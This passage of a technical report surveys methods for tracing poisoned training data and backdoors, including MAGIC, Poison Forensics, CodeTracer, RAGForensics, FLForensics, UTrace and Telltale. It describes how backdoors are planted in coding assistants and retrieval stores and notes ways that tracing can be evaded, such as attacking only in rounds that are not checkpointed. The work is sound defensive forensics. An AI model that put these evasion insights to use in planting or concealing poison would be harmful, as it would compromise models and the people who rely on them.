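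Panda and colleagues explain why a mean isn't enough to rank files. Suppose removing one file always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once will probably notice a benefit only from removing the first file, while one who trains many models and keeps the best gains more from removing the second. In general, such cases have no single correct ranking. Panda and colleagues argue, however, that training consists of so many similar small steps that the trade-off approaches the bell-curve form, so files can be ranked by μ.

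f-INE estimates μ by comparing gradients at many checkpoints of a single run. At each checkpoint, it measures how well the gradient of the test output matches the gradients of a random batch that includes S, then does the same for a batch without S. It also trains a second model alongside and subtracts that model's measurements to remove trends common to both.

The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They added 50 subtly hostile instructions and answers about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to LIMA, a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 examples. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, though each figure comes from only ten questions. For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores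 varied 64% less across three training runs than those of LESS.

One planted example was a gentle story about Biden's childhood with a few cynical remarks. LESS, which averages over checkpoints, scored it 0.04. Its f-INE score was 2.64, because the example's gradient matched the test output strongly at some checkpoints and barely at others.

The list still needs a lot of checking, since only about one in seven of the top-ranked examples was planted. f-INE also uses checkpoints from one training run in place of many separate runs. Its scores were steadier than LESS's, but Panda and colleagues did not check them against hundreds of retrained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model.

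### Replaying the run that produced the model

MAGIC analyzes a particular training run by removing chance from the calculation. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the model's starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. They also give each training example an adjustable weight, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is absent. The same example weights then always produce the same model, so slightly lowering one example's weight has a definite effect on the loss on the bad output.

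The calculation goes backwards through training:

1. Start with the finished model and calculate how the loss on the bad output responds to a small change in the model's weights.
2. Load the state of training just before the last step, together with the batch used in that step. Calculate how much each example in the batch affected the loss through that step.
3. Calculate how the loss responds to a small change in this earlier state, then repeat the process for the previous step, back to the start.
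4. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps that used it.

Unlike TracIn, MAGIC follows each small change through all the later steps, which may amplify it or cancel it out.

To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices and compared the actual loss with MAGIC's prediction. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated the rank correlation, where 1 means the predictions put the outcomes in the right order. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

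MAGIC becomes less accurate when more data is removed, for example 20%, because it extends a straight line from the original run. This could be a serious problem for tracing backdoors. If 500 poisoned documents are twice as many as an attack needs, making any one of them count slightly less changes almost nothing. Their scores will all be close to zero, and so will the sum, even though removing all 500 would destroy the backdoor. The published tests removed random examples, so they don't show how MAGIC handles this case.

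Replaying the run for one output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is realistic for many fine-tuned models, but hardly for pre-training a large one. The amount of compute doesn't depend on the number of suspects, however. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that one replay gives every example a score, and that the sum of any group's scores predicts the effect of removing that group. A company can therefore compare all its vendors after a single replay. It can also use one replay for the average loss over many reported outputs if it doesn't need a separate answer for each.

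Long training runs can also make many scores unusable. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to the full training run of an arithmetic model with 86 million parameters, the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies a number by at least 10⁵², far beyond the roughly 10³⁸ that the standard 32-bit format can hold. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Capping the numbers made all the scores finite, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, which could easily be chance with so few tests.

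Tracing worked much better over shorter stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint and traced only the next 100 steps. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 at four stages of learning. Investigators who suspect data from a particular week of training could use this approach if they have a checkpoint from just before that week, but they would learn only about the data used in the steps they traced.

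Even an accurate ranking of training examples by influence applies only to the run it was computed for. When Lee and colleagues traced the same blocks of text in runs with a different seed, batch size or training algorithm, the new rankings had almost no correlation with the old ones (at most 0.09). The types of text with the strongest effects, helpful or harmful, stayed much the same. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar stability for broad categories of text, apart from one abnormal run. A company therefore can't train a substitute model and use its ranking to identify the file that caused the backdoor in the deployed model, though the substitute may give a fair idea of which kinds of data to examine.

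To replay the run that produced the deployed model, the company needs the training data in its exact order, the starting weights, the training code and its settings, and the state of the random-number generator. It also needs the optimiser state, the running averages that many training programs use to set the size of each step. MAGIC can recalculate the model at any step from a few saved states if the hardware gives the same results again, so the company doesn't need a copy from every step. Lee and colleagues resumed an interrupted run at 97% of its length using the saved model weights, optimiser state, position in the data and random-number state.

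Even with good records, MAGIC works only if slightly changing how much an example counts has a smooth, predictable effect, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted the training algorithm to make it smoother, but a company that retrains with such changes after an incident will produce a different model from the one it deployed. They also suggest treating the model after the first few hundred training steps as the starting point, which leaves the effects of data used in those steps out of the calculation.

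## Searching for the poisoned examples after an incident

MAGIC needs detailed records of the training run, and many companies won't have kept them. Investigators can still search for the poisoned examples directly with only the finished model, its training data and a reported bad output. They need to identify which examples belong to the attack, but not how much each one contributed. Poison Forensics finds these examples by ruling out large groups of clean data. CodeTracer, a newer method for coding assistants, looks for training files that contain the same unsafe code as the bad output.

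### Ruling out innocent data

Shan and colleagues designed Poison Forensics in 2021 for classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. Suppose a model that reads road signs mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. The investigators have this image, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data. The search works as follows:

1. Map every training example by its effect on the weights. The program computes the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about the example, which means giving every category the same probability. Examples that shaped the weights in similar ways get similar gradients. The program uses only the weights of the model's last layer, and for large models a random 1% of those is enough.
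2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Unlearn one cluster. Starting from the original model, the program trains a little further, so that the model loses its opinion about the examples in the cluster but keeps what it learned from all the others. This approximates retraining without the cluster.
4. Replay the bad output. The program shows the stop sign to the altered model and measures the loss on the answer "speed limit".
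5. If the loss hasn't risen, the attack is no weaker, so discard the cluster as innocent.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples until the test clears neither cluster. The examples left over are the suspects.

A cluster counts as innocent if

loss on the bad output in the original model ≥ loss on the bad output after unlearning the cluster

A low loss here means that the model assigns a high probability to the attacker's answer. In one experiment with small photographs, the original model's loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

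The attack gets stronger when innocent data disappears because the poison then makes up more of what is left. Shan and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which training always finds the model with the lowest average loss. The original model then does at least as well as the altered one on the original data, and the altered model does at least as well on the reduced data. When the two inequalities are combined, the losses on clean data cancel. If *p* is the share of poison before the removal and *q* the share afterwards, what remains is

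(*q* − *p*) × (loss on poisoned inputs before − loss on poisoned inputs after) ≥ 0

If the loss falls, the second factor is positive, so *q* is at least *p*. The removed cluster therefore contained no more than its proportional share of poison.

A cluster with a below-average share of poison may still contain some, and the program would discard the whole cluster as innocent. Shan and colleagues report that the discarded clusters contained only clean data in practice. But their system missed up to 3.2% of the poison, so it must have discarded a few poisoned examples along with the clean ones.

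### Where Poison Forensics works

Shan and colleagues tested Poison Forensics on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering photographs, faces and malicious software, with 1,000 bad outputs for each. Its precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8%. Influence functions achieved less than 69% on both measures against one of the simplest attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors, while Poison Forensics took about two and a half hours on one.

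Poison Forensics also worked against attacks that defeated older defences. In one, the trigger was a pair of glasses worn by the person in the photograph. A defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger found none of the poisoned examples, while Poison Forensics found 97.1% of them.

The poisoned photographs that it missed in this test had done little harm. Leaving them out of the attack lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs. A company that wants to repair its model can ignore such misses. They matter more to someone looking for accomplices, because a poisoned file that failed to work can still lead to the person who planted it.

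Poison Forensics can also recognise errors not caused by poisoning. Unlearning either cluster tends to weaken such an error, so the test rules out neither cluster in the first round. The system correctly classified all 2,500 such errors, including 2,000 that came from inputs altered after training to fool the model. In tests against attackers who knew how the system worked, precision and recall stayed above 91%.

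These results apply when the model is a classifier and the investigator has all the training data. In four of the nine tests, 10% of the training data was poisoned, which is far more than an attacker could easily place in a large web collection. In the other five, it was 1% or 0.01%.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, later found that Poison Forensics does worse when some categories have far more training examples than others. GAS, the renormalised influence method, had the same weakness. A plausible reason is that clean examples of the attacker's chosen category push the model towards the same answer as the poison. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues built for training shared among many participants, corrects for this.

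The method does much worse on code. When Gao and colleagues applied it to poisoned coding assistants, it missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged between 68 and 330 clean ones. They explain that attackers write planted code to look ordinary, so it doesn't form its own cluster. The poison's rarity can't fully explain the poor results, because planted files made up about 0.025% of the data in most of these tests, and Poison Forensics had succeeded on images when only 0.01% of the data was poisoned.

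### Searching by behaviour

CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, doesn't examine the model at all. It compares the training files with the programmer's report in three steps:

1. Describe the unsafe behaviour. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the report and writes a structured description called a fingerprint. This names the type of vulnerability, reduces the code to its simplest form, explains the danger and lists disguises that an attacker might use. It also quotes the suspicious snippet.
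2. Retrieve similar code. A smaller model, trained on code, converts the snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers that reflect what the code does. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, so an attacker can't hide a short malicious function in a long harmless file. The program keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
3. Judge each candidate. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether the file shows the same unsafe behaviour.

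For `verify=False`, the fingerprint would describe a web request that doesn't verify the server's identity. The judge should then detect that behaviour even in a file that imports the library under another name.

CodeTracer's three steps all help it find the planted files. In tests with one type of insecure code, it missed 31% to 51% of these files without the fingerprint, 40% to 95% when it retrieved files by ordinary text similarity, and 40% to 85% when a clustering program replaced the judge.

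The default test used the mixture already described, 20 planted files and 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues tried eight attacks with each of three insecure calls: `verify=False`, a call that builds web pages in a way that can let an attacker run code, and one that opens a program to connections from every network. One attack planted seven variants of each file, for a total of 140. Across all 24 combinations, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. Each search took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

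The choice of judge made little difference. With five other language models, including an open-weight one, CodeTracer missed at most 4%. The number of candidate files mattered more. Keeping only 250 raised the miss rate to between 5% and 9%, but keeping 5,000 was no better than keeping 500.

CodeTracer also found most of the planted files in some harder attacks. In one, the unsafe behaviour arose only when several functions, each harmless on its own, worked together. CodeTracer missed 2% of the planted files in that attack, while the next best method missed 41%. In two tests against attackers who knew how CodeTracer worked, it missed 5% and 2%.

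Gao and colleagues then increased the number of clean files to eight million without adding any poison. CodeTracer still missed no more than 2% of the planted files, even though the retrieval step had to find 20 files among 100 times as many candidates.

The reported false positive rate of 0.00 for this test is not very informative. If the judge still saw only 500 candidates, it could flag at most about 480 clean files, or 0.006% of eight million. The rate would round to 0.00 even if the judge flagged every candidate, so precision could have been anywhere from about 4% to nearly 100%.

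### Why most flagged files can be innocent

As the `verify=False` experiment showed, a tiny false positive rate can still mean low precision. The calculation is

precision = planted files found / (planted files found + clean files flagged)

Suppose a detector finds 97% of 20 planted files and wrongly flags 0.1% of 80,000 clean ones. On average, it flags 19.4 planted files and 80 clean ones, so its precision, the share of flagged files that are planted, is 19.4 / 99.4, or about 20%.

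The result depends heavily on how common the poison is. The table applies the same detector to different collections.

| Planted files | Clean files | Planted files found | Clean files flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80,000 | 19.4 | 80 | 20% |
| 140 | 80,000 | 135.8 | 80 | 63% |
| 8,000 | 80,000 | 7,760 | 80 | 99% |
| 20 | 8,000,000 | 19.4 | 8,000 | 0.2% |

CodeTracer's results follow this pattern. Its precision works out at between 22% and 44% for the attacks with 20 planted files, and between 72% and 83% for the attack with 140. Precision was higher in the second case only because there were more poisoned files to find.

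The headline false positive rate also understates how often the judge wrongly flags the clean files it reviews. In the tests with 20 planted files, the retrieval step had already excluded 79,520 clean files, so the judge reviewed only about 480. It wrongly flagged 25 to 72 of those, or 5% to 15%. An investigator who gives the same language model a hand-picked list of suspicious files should expect error rates closer to these than to the headline 0.1%.

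High precision in an experiment with plenty of poison may not carry over to a real case with much less. In the simplest photograph test, where 10% of the data was poison, Poison Forensics had a precision of 99.5%, which means it wrongly flagged about 0.055% of the clean photographs. At the same rate, it would flag about 44 of 80,000 clean files, and if only 20 files were planted, its precision would drop to about 31%. The error rate can change when poison is rarer, and Poison Forensics kept its precision above 98% in the two tests with 0.01% poison. But a company can't assume similar precision on its own data without testing it.

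A further check can shorten the list considerably. Suppose it keeps 97% of the planted files that the first detector flagged, but only 5% of the clean ones. About 18.8 of the 19.4 planted files and 4 of the 80 clean files would remain, and precision would rise from 20% to about 82%.

A second check of the flagged files helps only if it doesn't repeat the first check's mistakes. Asking another language model the same question would probably help little, because CodeTracer's question is only whether a file shows the unsafe behaviour, not whether someone planted it. The correct answer can be "yes" even for a file that a careless programmer wrote. Once the investigator has identified the trigger by deleting parts of the prompt, searching the flagged files for it would be more useful.

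### Resemblance and causation

The main objection to CodeTracer is that it finds code that resembles the bad output but may not have caused it. Given the same report and files, CodeTracer would return much the same list even if the company had never trained the model on those files.

Removing the flagged files and retraining directly tests whether those files caused the attack. This cut attack success rates, which had ranged from 17% to 89%, to 3% or lower in every case.

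The less accurate methods provide a useful comparison, because they removed only some of the planted files. One attack succeeded on 65% of prompts before any removal. Removing the files flagged by four different methods gave these results:

| Planted files missed | Clean files removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 65 | 68% |
| 53% | 283 | 40% |
| 17% | 217 | 20% |
| 1% (CodeTracer) | 36 | 1% |

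The first row shows that removing dozens of clean files doesn't weaken the backdoor when most of the planted ones stay. The more planted files a method removed, the less often the attack worked, as expected if those files caused it. Leaving even a few planted files is risky when repairing a model. In the third row, three or four were enough for the attack to succeed on a fifth of the prompts.

So the planted files, as a group, caused the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show whether the clean files on CodeTracer's list contributed, because they were removed at the same time. To help clear them, the company could do another round of training with the files that lack the trigger restored and only those that contain it left out. If the backdoor doesn't return, the restored files couldn't have produced it by themselves. The change in the backdoor's success rate should be large enough to see in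 a few training runs.

CodeTracer may also confuse two attackers who planted the same insecure code. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting four attacks into the training data together and reporting a bad output from only one of them. CodeTracer found at least 98% of the files responsible, again with a reported false positive rate of 0.00. But at the default size, the other three attacks would have contributed 60 files. Flagging all 60 would have added only 0.075 percentage points to the false positive rate, which could still have rounded to 0.00.

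There is some reason to suspect that it did flag them, because the four attacks hide the same insecure call in different ways, and the fingerprint is meant to capture the call however it is hidden. The example fingerprint that Gao and colleagues print describes the insecure code in detail but omits the comment that served as the trigger. If a different person had planted each set of files, investigators might blame three people for an incident that only the fourth had caused. All four would be guilty of planting malicious code, but a court or an insurer would want to know which of them caused the damage.

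A search based on similarity can miss harmful data that doesn't resemble the bad output. CodeTracer assumes that the output inherits recognisable features from the poisoned files. This assumption held even for the attack with 140 files, which replaced key words of the insecure code with random text. It would fail for the student model that learned from number sequences to answer in French, because searching its training data for French would find nothing.

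CodeTracer also searches only the fine-tuning data, since Gao and colleagues assume that the base model is clean. If the base model's supplier trained it on poisoned web pages, CodeTracer might still list careless programmers from the fine-tuning set. Retraining without their files would reveal the mistake, because the backdoor would remain.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

Testing whether poisoned text caused an answer is much easier when the text is stored outside the model. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document store for relevant texts and gives them to the language model with the user's question. An attacker can change the answer by adding false texts to the store, without touching the training data.

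RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), starts from a user's question and the wrong answer it received. It retrieves the five most relevant texts and uses a language model to check whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It then sets aside the flagged texts and searches again until it has found five that the model classifies as harmless.

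In tests with three attacks on three sets of questions, the system missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. These error rates are much less of a problem here than they would be in a training set, because the attacker had planted five texts for each question, and about half the texts the judge saw were planted. Even at the worst of these rates, about 97% of the flagged texts would be planted. Against attackers who knew how the system worked, it missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts.

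The investigator can then delete the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the wrong answer remains, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack wasn't the cause. This test takes seconds, and the investigator can repeat it as often as necessary, whereas the same test on a trained model requires retraining. The method needs a specific wrong answer to look for, so it can't trace attacks that produce random errors.

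RAGForensics also depends on a capable judge model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, rebuilt it with each of three smaller models as the judge. It detected 85% to 99% of the attacks, depending on the model and the set of questions.

Even good evidence that certain texts shaped an answer doesn't show that anyone planted them. Chen and colleagues' detector, TRACE, measures which words in the retrieved texts most influence the model and raises an alarm when the same words stand out in several texts. It raised false alarms for about 13% of ordinary questions when the store contained no poisoned texts. When at least three harmless texts agreed on the correct answer, false alarms rose to 39% (20 of 51 tests). In 16 of those tests, the flagged words matched the correct answer, so the texts may well have shaped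 the model's response only because they were right.

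## Tracing poison when the data stays with private owners

CodeTracer and Poison Forensics work only if investigators can read every training file, and owners of private data often won't allow that. Suppose ten banks jointly train a coding assistant for banking software without showing one another their code, and the assistant starts to suggest `verify=False`. An investigator would have the model and the bad output but couldn't open any of the training files.

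Contracts and privacy law can also keep investigators from seeing the training data. A vendor may let a company train on its data but forbid the company to share it. Medical and financial records contain personal information, and *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) notes that the law may require owners to delete such records after lending them for training. The evidence may therefore be gone by the time someone reports a bad output.

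The banks could train their assistant in two ways. In federated learning, each owner trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. In secure multi-party computation, the owners split their data into random-looking pieces, and several servers train on the pieces without seeing the original data. Either way, tracing has to identify the owner of the poisoned data without exposing that owner's files.

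### How federated learning works

A central server coordinates training in rounds. In each round, it sends the current model to the data owners, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is its new weights minus the weights it received. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and adds the result to the model.

A malicious client can poison its own data or send a doctored update. The server can screen for suspicious updates during training, but honest clients also send very different updates if their data differs. In one test by Jia and colleagues, a screening method missed 17 of 20 malicious clients and wrongly flagged 43 of 80 honest ones.

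### Scoring clients with FLForensics

FLForensics starts after the attack, with one bad output. It examines updates and not data, so it can also trace doctored updates that leave nothing suspicious in a client's files. Suppose the model has mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit sign:

1. During training, the server saves a checkpoint every ten rounds, with the current model and every client's update.
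2. After the report, the server scores each client on the bad output. A positive score means that the client's updates made the answer "speed limit" more likely for this image:

   score = − sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (gradient of the loss on the bad output) · (client's update)

3. The server calculates a second score in the same way for a comparison input, usually random noise labelled "speed limit". An honest client with many photographs of speed limit signs pushes the model towards that answer for almost any image, so it scores high on both inputs. An attacker scores high mainly on the bad output.
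4. A clustering program groups clients with similar pairs of scores. The server keeps the groups with a positive average score on the bad output.
5. For each remaining group, the server divides the comparison score by the score on the bad output. It accuses the groups whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined. It judges clients that fit no group individually, by the same limit.

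Suppose one group averages 6 on the bad output and 1 on the comparison input, while another group of the same size averages 5 and 8. Their ratios are 0.17 and 1.6, and the combined ratio is 9/11, or 0.82. The server flags the first group but not the second.

Under this rule, FLForensics will flag someone as malicious whenever any group has a positive score, even if the model's mistake wasn't caused by poisoning. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it.

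Jia and colleagues therefore suggest first checking whether every group's two scores are of similar size and, if they are, treating the error as an ordinary mistake. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 errors caused by an attack and 49 of 50 ordinary ones. But if only one reported error in 100 came from an attack, about two thirds of the errors classified as attacks would be ordinary mistakes.

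### What the guarantee covers

Jia and colleagues prove that the scores put clients in the right order, given a formal definition of poisoning. The definition compares what would happen if the server applied only one client's update. For every saved round, and for every pair of a malicious and an honest client, it requires that

loss on the bad output after the malicious update ≤ loss on the bad output after the honest update

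loss on the comparison input after the honest update ≤ loss on the comparison input after the malicious update

The proof also assumes that the loss changes linearly near the current weights, that every client takes part in every saved round, and that the comparison input is a real example of the attacker's chosen category. Under these assumptions, a malicious client scores at least as high on the bad output as an honest client, and its comparison score minus its bad-output score is no larger than an honest client's.

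These results follow almost directly from the definition, so the guarantee is useful only if real attackers fit that definition. The guarantee also covers only the rounds in which the server saved a checkpoint, so it would not apply to a malicious client that behaved honestly in those rounds.

FLForensics missed 7 of 20 malicious clients when they attacked in a random 20% of rounds, although the attack success rate also fell from 68% to 20%. Jia and colleagues do not report a test in which clients knew which rounds were saved as checkpoints and avoided attacking in them. Choosing those rounds at random and keeping them secret would make them harder to avoid.

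### Accuracy and storage

The main tests covered three attacks on each of five datasets, four of images and one of tweets. A fifth of the clients were malicious, usually 20 out of 100. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it accused at most three honest clients and missed at most two malicious ones. Without the comparison input, it wrongly accused ten of 80 honest clients in the default test.

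Retraining without the accused clients gives some evidence that they caused the attack. In a test where FLForensics had missed two of the 20 malicious clients, retraining this way lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

In the default test, the server saved 150 checkpoints, which took 15.22 GB. With ten checkpoints, FLForensics still found all the malicious clients but wrongly flagged three honest ones. Storage grows with the number of checkpoints, the number of clients and the size of the model. With 100 clients and a language model of a billion weights, stored at four bytes each, 150 checkpoints would take about 60 terabytes and ten would take about 4 terabytes.

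One of the published storage figures looks too low. Jia and colleagues report 22.20 GB for 100 checkpoints of ResNet-50 with 40 clients, but that network has about 24 million weights, so storing a full copy for each client at each checkpoint should take nearly 400 GB.

### Training on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation hides even the updates. Suppose a bank wants to hide the number 7 from three servers, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum. The bank picks two numbers at random, say 34 and 90, then chooses 83 as the third so that the total, 207, ends in 07. It sends one number to each server. Even if two servers combine their numbers, they can't work out the 7.

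The servers can still calculate with these pieces, called shares. If another bank splits the number 5 into 12, 61 and 32, each server adds its two shares. The results, 46, 51 and 15, add up to 112. Dropping the hundreds leaves 12, which is 7 + 5. Multiplication is slower because the servers have to exchange messages. Training a model takes an enormous number of multiplications, so this kind of training is very slow.

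### Scoring owners with UTrace

UTrace, the system that Rose and colleagues built, uses the renormalised gradient comparison from GAS but produces a score for each owner. In outline:

1. At selected checkpoints during training, the servers compute a gradient for every example. They use only the last layer or two of the model and compress each gradient with a random projection. They store the result as shares, so the owners can delete their data afterwards.
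2. When someone reports a bad output, the servers compute and compress its gradient at the same checkpoints.
3. They compare this gradient with every example's, as in GAS, to give each example a score.
4. Each owner's score is the average of its *k* highest-scoring examples. In the main image tests, *k* was 32.
5. The system reveals a ranking of the owners and, if the investigators want one, a list of those whose scores exceed a threshold.

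UTrace can detect small amounts of poison because it averages only the highest scores. Suppose a bank contributes 5,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. The poisoned examples score 0.9, while the clean ones average 0, and the highest clean scores are 0.3. The average over all the bank's examples is 0.009, barely different from an honest bank's average of 0. The average of the top 32 is 0.9, compared with 0.3 for an honest bank.

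The best *k* depends on the attack, which investigators won't know in advance. On the image data, values below 16 could miss the poisoned examples, and large values mixed them with too many clean ones.

UTrace compresses gradients to keep its records small. For 50,000 images and 50 checkpoints, it kept 64 numbers per gradient, or about 640 MB in total before the servers split the data into shares. Full gradients would have taken more than 100 terabytes.

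### UTrace and Camel compared

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* describes earlier work on audits that trace a fault to the responsible owner while keeping the data private. According to Rose and colleagues, Camel is the only earlier traceback system for this setting. It approximately unlearns each owner's data in turn and checks whether the bad output disappears.

Like leave-one-out influence, this can fail when two banks hold the same poison. UTrace's similarity scores don't depend on how many other owners hold copies of an example.

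The table shows the percentage of malicious owners that each method flagged when ten owners trained an image classifier. Rose and colleagues tested accuracy against an unlearning method like Camel's, and set both thresholds so that each method flagged about 0.1% of innocent owners.

| Attack | Unlearning, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | Unlearning, 4 malicious owners | UTrace, 4 malicious owners |
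|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch as trigger | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Patch, with random labels added to fool unlearning | 22.1% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Wrong labels for a group of similar images | 92.1% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Hidden trigger, labels left correct | 79.4% | 35.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| One target image, labels left correct | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

UTrace does much better than unlearning when an attacker tries to fool unlearning, and somewhat better when several owners share mislabelled images. It does worse against a hidden trigger with correct labels. Unlearning scored perfectly against the ordinary patch attack, but it falsely accused more honest owners than intended, 2.5% of them when one owner was malicious.

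The ranking can help even when no owner exceeds the threshold. In the attack on a single target image, UTrace flagged none of the four malicious owners, but its top-ranked owner was always malicious. This is a good reason to question the top-ranked owner first, but it isn't enough to justify expelling them.

Rose and colleagues compared the running times of UTrace and Camel. On a local network with servers that might break the protocol, UTrace's preparation took 1,372 hours and Camel's took 2,734. When the servers were assumed to follow the protocol, preparation took 374 hours for UTrace and 696 for Camel. Camel is faster once a report arrives. On the local network with servers that might break the protocol, it took 27 seconds, compared with about 190 to 220 seconds for UTrace. Over a slower, long-distance connection, Camel took 73 minutes and UTrace took about six hours.

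These figures are for a small image classifier, so the ten banks could hardly use this method to trace poison in a large coding assistant at present. Federated learning would be more practical for them, but FLForensics has not been shown to work on a model that writes code either.

### Data bought from a vendor

A company that buys data can usually read the examples but not find out who made them. Vendors such as Appen and Amazon Mechanical Turk gather work from many contributors and supply it to companies that train models. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Telltale, a test designed for vendors to run before they sell a dataset. The test needs only the examples and their labels, so a buyer could run it too.

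The tester trains an ordinary model on the dataset and records the loss on every example after each pass through the data. The model learns the backdoor as a separate task, so the losses on poisoned examples fluctuate differently from those on clean ones. The difference is clearest late in training, so Telltale discards the earlier losses. A small network compresses the remaining losses, and a Fourier transform breaks them down into frequencies. A clustering program then looks for examples that differ from the rest. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance, so the program can leave a clean dataset mostly in one group.

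In a test with 1% poisoned images and a visible patch as the trigger, Telltale found 99.9% of the poison and flagged 0.17% of the clean images. It found about 96% of the poison and flagged 0.61% of the clean images in a test of Narcissus, a much stealthier attack that leaves every label correct and needs to poison only 0.05% of the images.

In a dataset of 50,000 images, however, 0.05% is 25 images. Telltale would find about 24 of them and wrongly flag about 305 clean ones, a precision of 7%. On a clean version of the dataset, it flagged 1.24%, or about 620 images. So a buyer who got hundreds of flagged images couldn't tell from the number alone whether anyone had poisoned the dataset.

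The vendor can learn more from the same list because it knows which account submitted each image. Suppose 1,000 contributors supplied 50 images each, and one of them supplied all 25 poisoned images. At the Narcissus error rate, an honest contributor would have 0.3 flagged images on average, while the attacker would have about 24. The vendor could then clearly single out the attacker's account, even though 93% of the flagged images would be false alarms.

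An attacker could avoid this by submitting one poisoned image from each of 25 accounts. A careless contributor could also look guilty. In two tests, Gao, Peng and colleagues found that the trained model had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged, so someone who often mislabels images might collect many flags. The vendor would need to check the flagged images, and perhaps the account's other work, before accusing anyone.

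### What the logs reveal

A buyer might reasonably want the right to have the vendor trace flagged examples to accounts, but the vendor might reasonably refuse to name its workers. The same conflict arises with every log that helps with tracing.

| Log | What it can expose | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each client's updates | Information about the client's private data, if someone breaks into the server | Scores for individual clients |
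| Gradients stored as shares | Information about the data, if enough servers conspire to combine their shares | The ability to trace after the owners delete their data |
| Scores for individual examples | Whether a particular record was in the training data | A way to find the bad files within an owner's data |
| The vendor's account records | Contributors' identities and work | The link from an example to the account that submitted it |

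Jia and colleagues point out that saving updates adds little risk if an attacker already controls the server during training, since the attacker can copy them as they arrive. The added risk comes from a later break-in. A company can reduce it by deleting old checkpoints, but this method then couldn't trace a backdoor reported after the deletion. Some federated systems also encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum, which protects clients well but prevents FLForensics from scoring them individually.

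As a compromise, UTrace reveals scores for owners but not for single examples. The accused bank can then search its own code, for instance with CodeTracer, and show investigators only the files it finds. But a guilty bank could delete the evidence before searching.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem with Arc, a system that cryptographically links private training, the model's later use and audits. Each owner commits to its data with a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match if the data changed. An auditor can then check that the data an owner presents at the audit is the same data it used in training. The commitment doesn't show where the owner got the data.

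### When the contributor copied the poison

Suppose an attacker planted `verify=False` in a useful function in a public repository, and one of the ten banks copied the function. The trace correctly leads to this bank, because the assistant learned the insecure call from its data. Removing that data may well repair the model, but the bank may also be a victim of the attack.

Neither FLForensics nor UTrace can distinguish an owner who wrote poisoned data from one who unknowingly copied it. In FLForensics, Jia and colleagues define a malicious client by the effect of its updates, whatever its intentions. UTrace compares gradients, and a poisoned file has the same gradient at a given checkpoint whoever wrote it. The owners that either system identifies as "malicious" are therefore those whose data or updates appear to have promoted the bad output.

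If several unrelated banks have high scores, a shared public source becomes more plausible, although the banks could also be working together. UTrace may work less well if the repository is popular, because it flags owners who stand out and assumes that fewer than half are malicious. If six of the ten banks had copied the function, the four clean banks would be the ones that stood out.

To find out where the function came from, the accused bank can hash its files and, without sharing them, look for the same hashes in a public archive, though even a small edit would prevent a match. Its version history may show when an employee added the function and from which address. If the public copy is older and the history records an ordinary import, the bank has a good defence, and the investigators should turn to the public repository.

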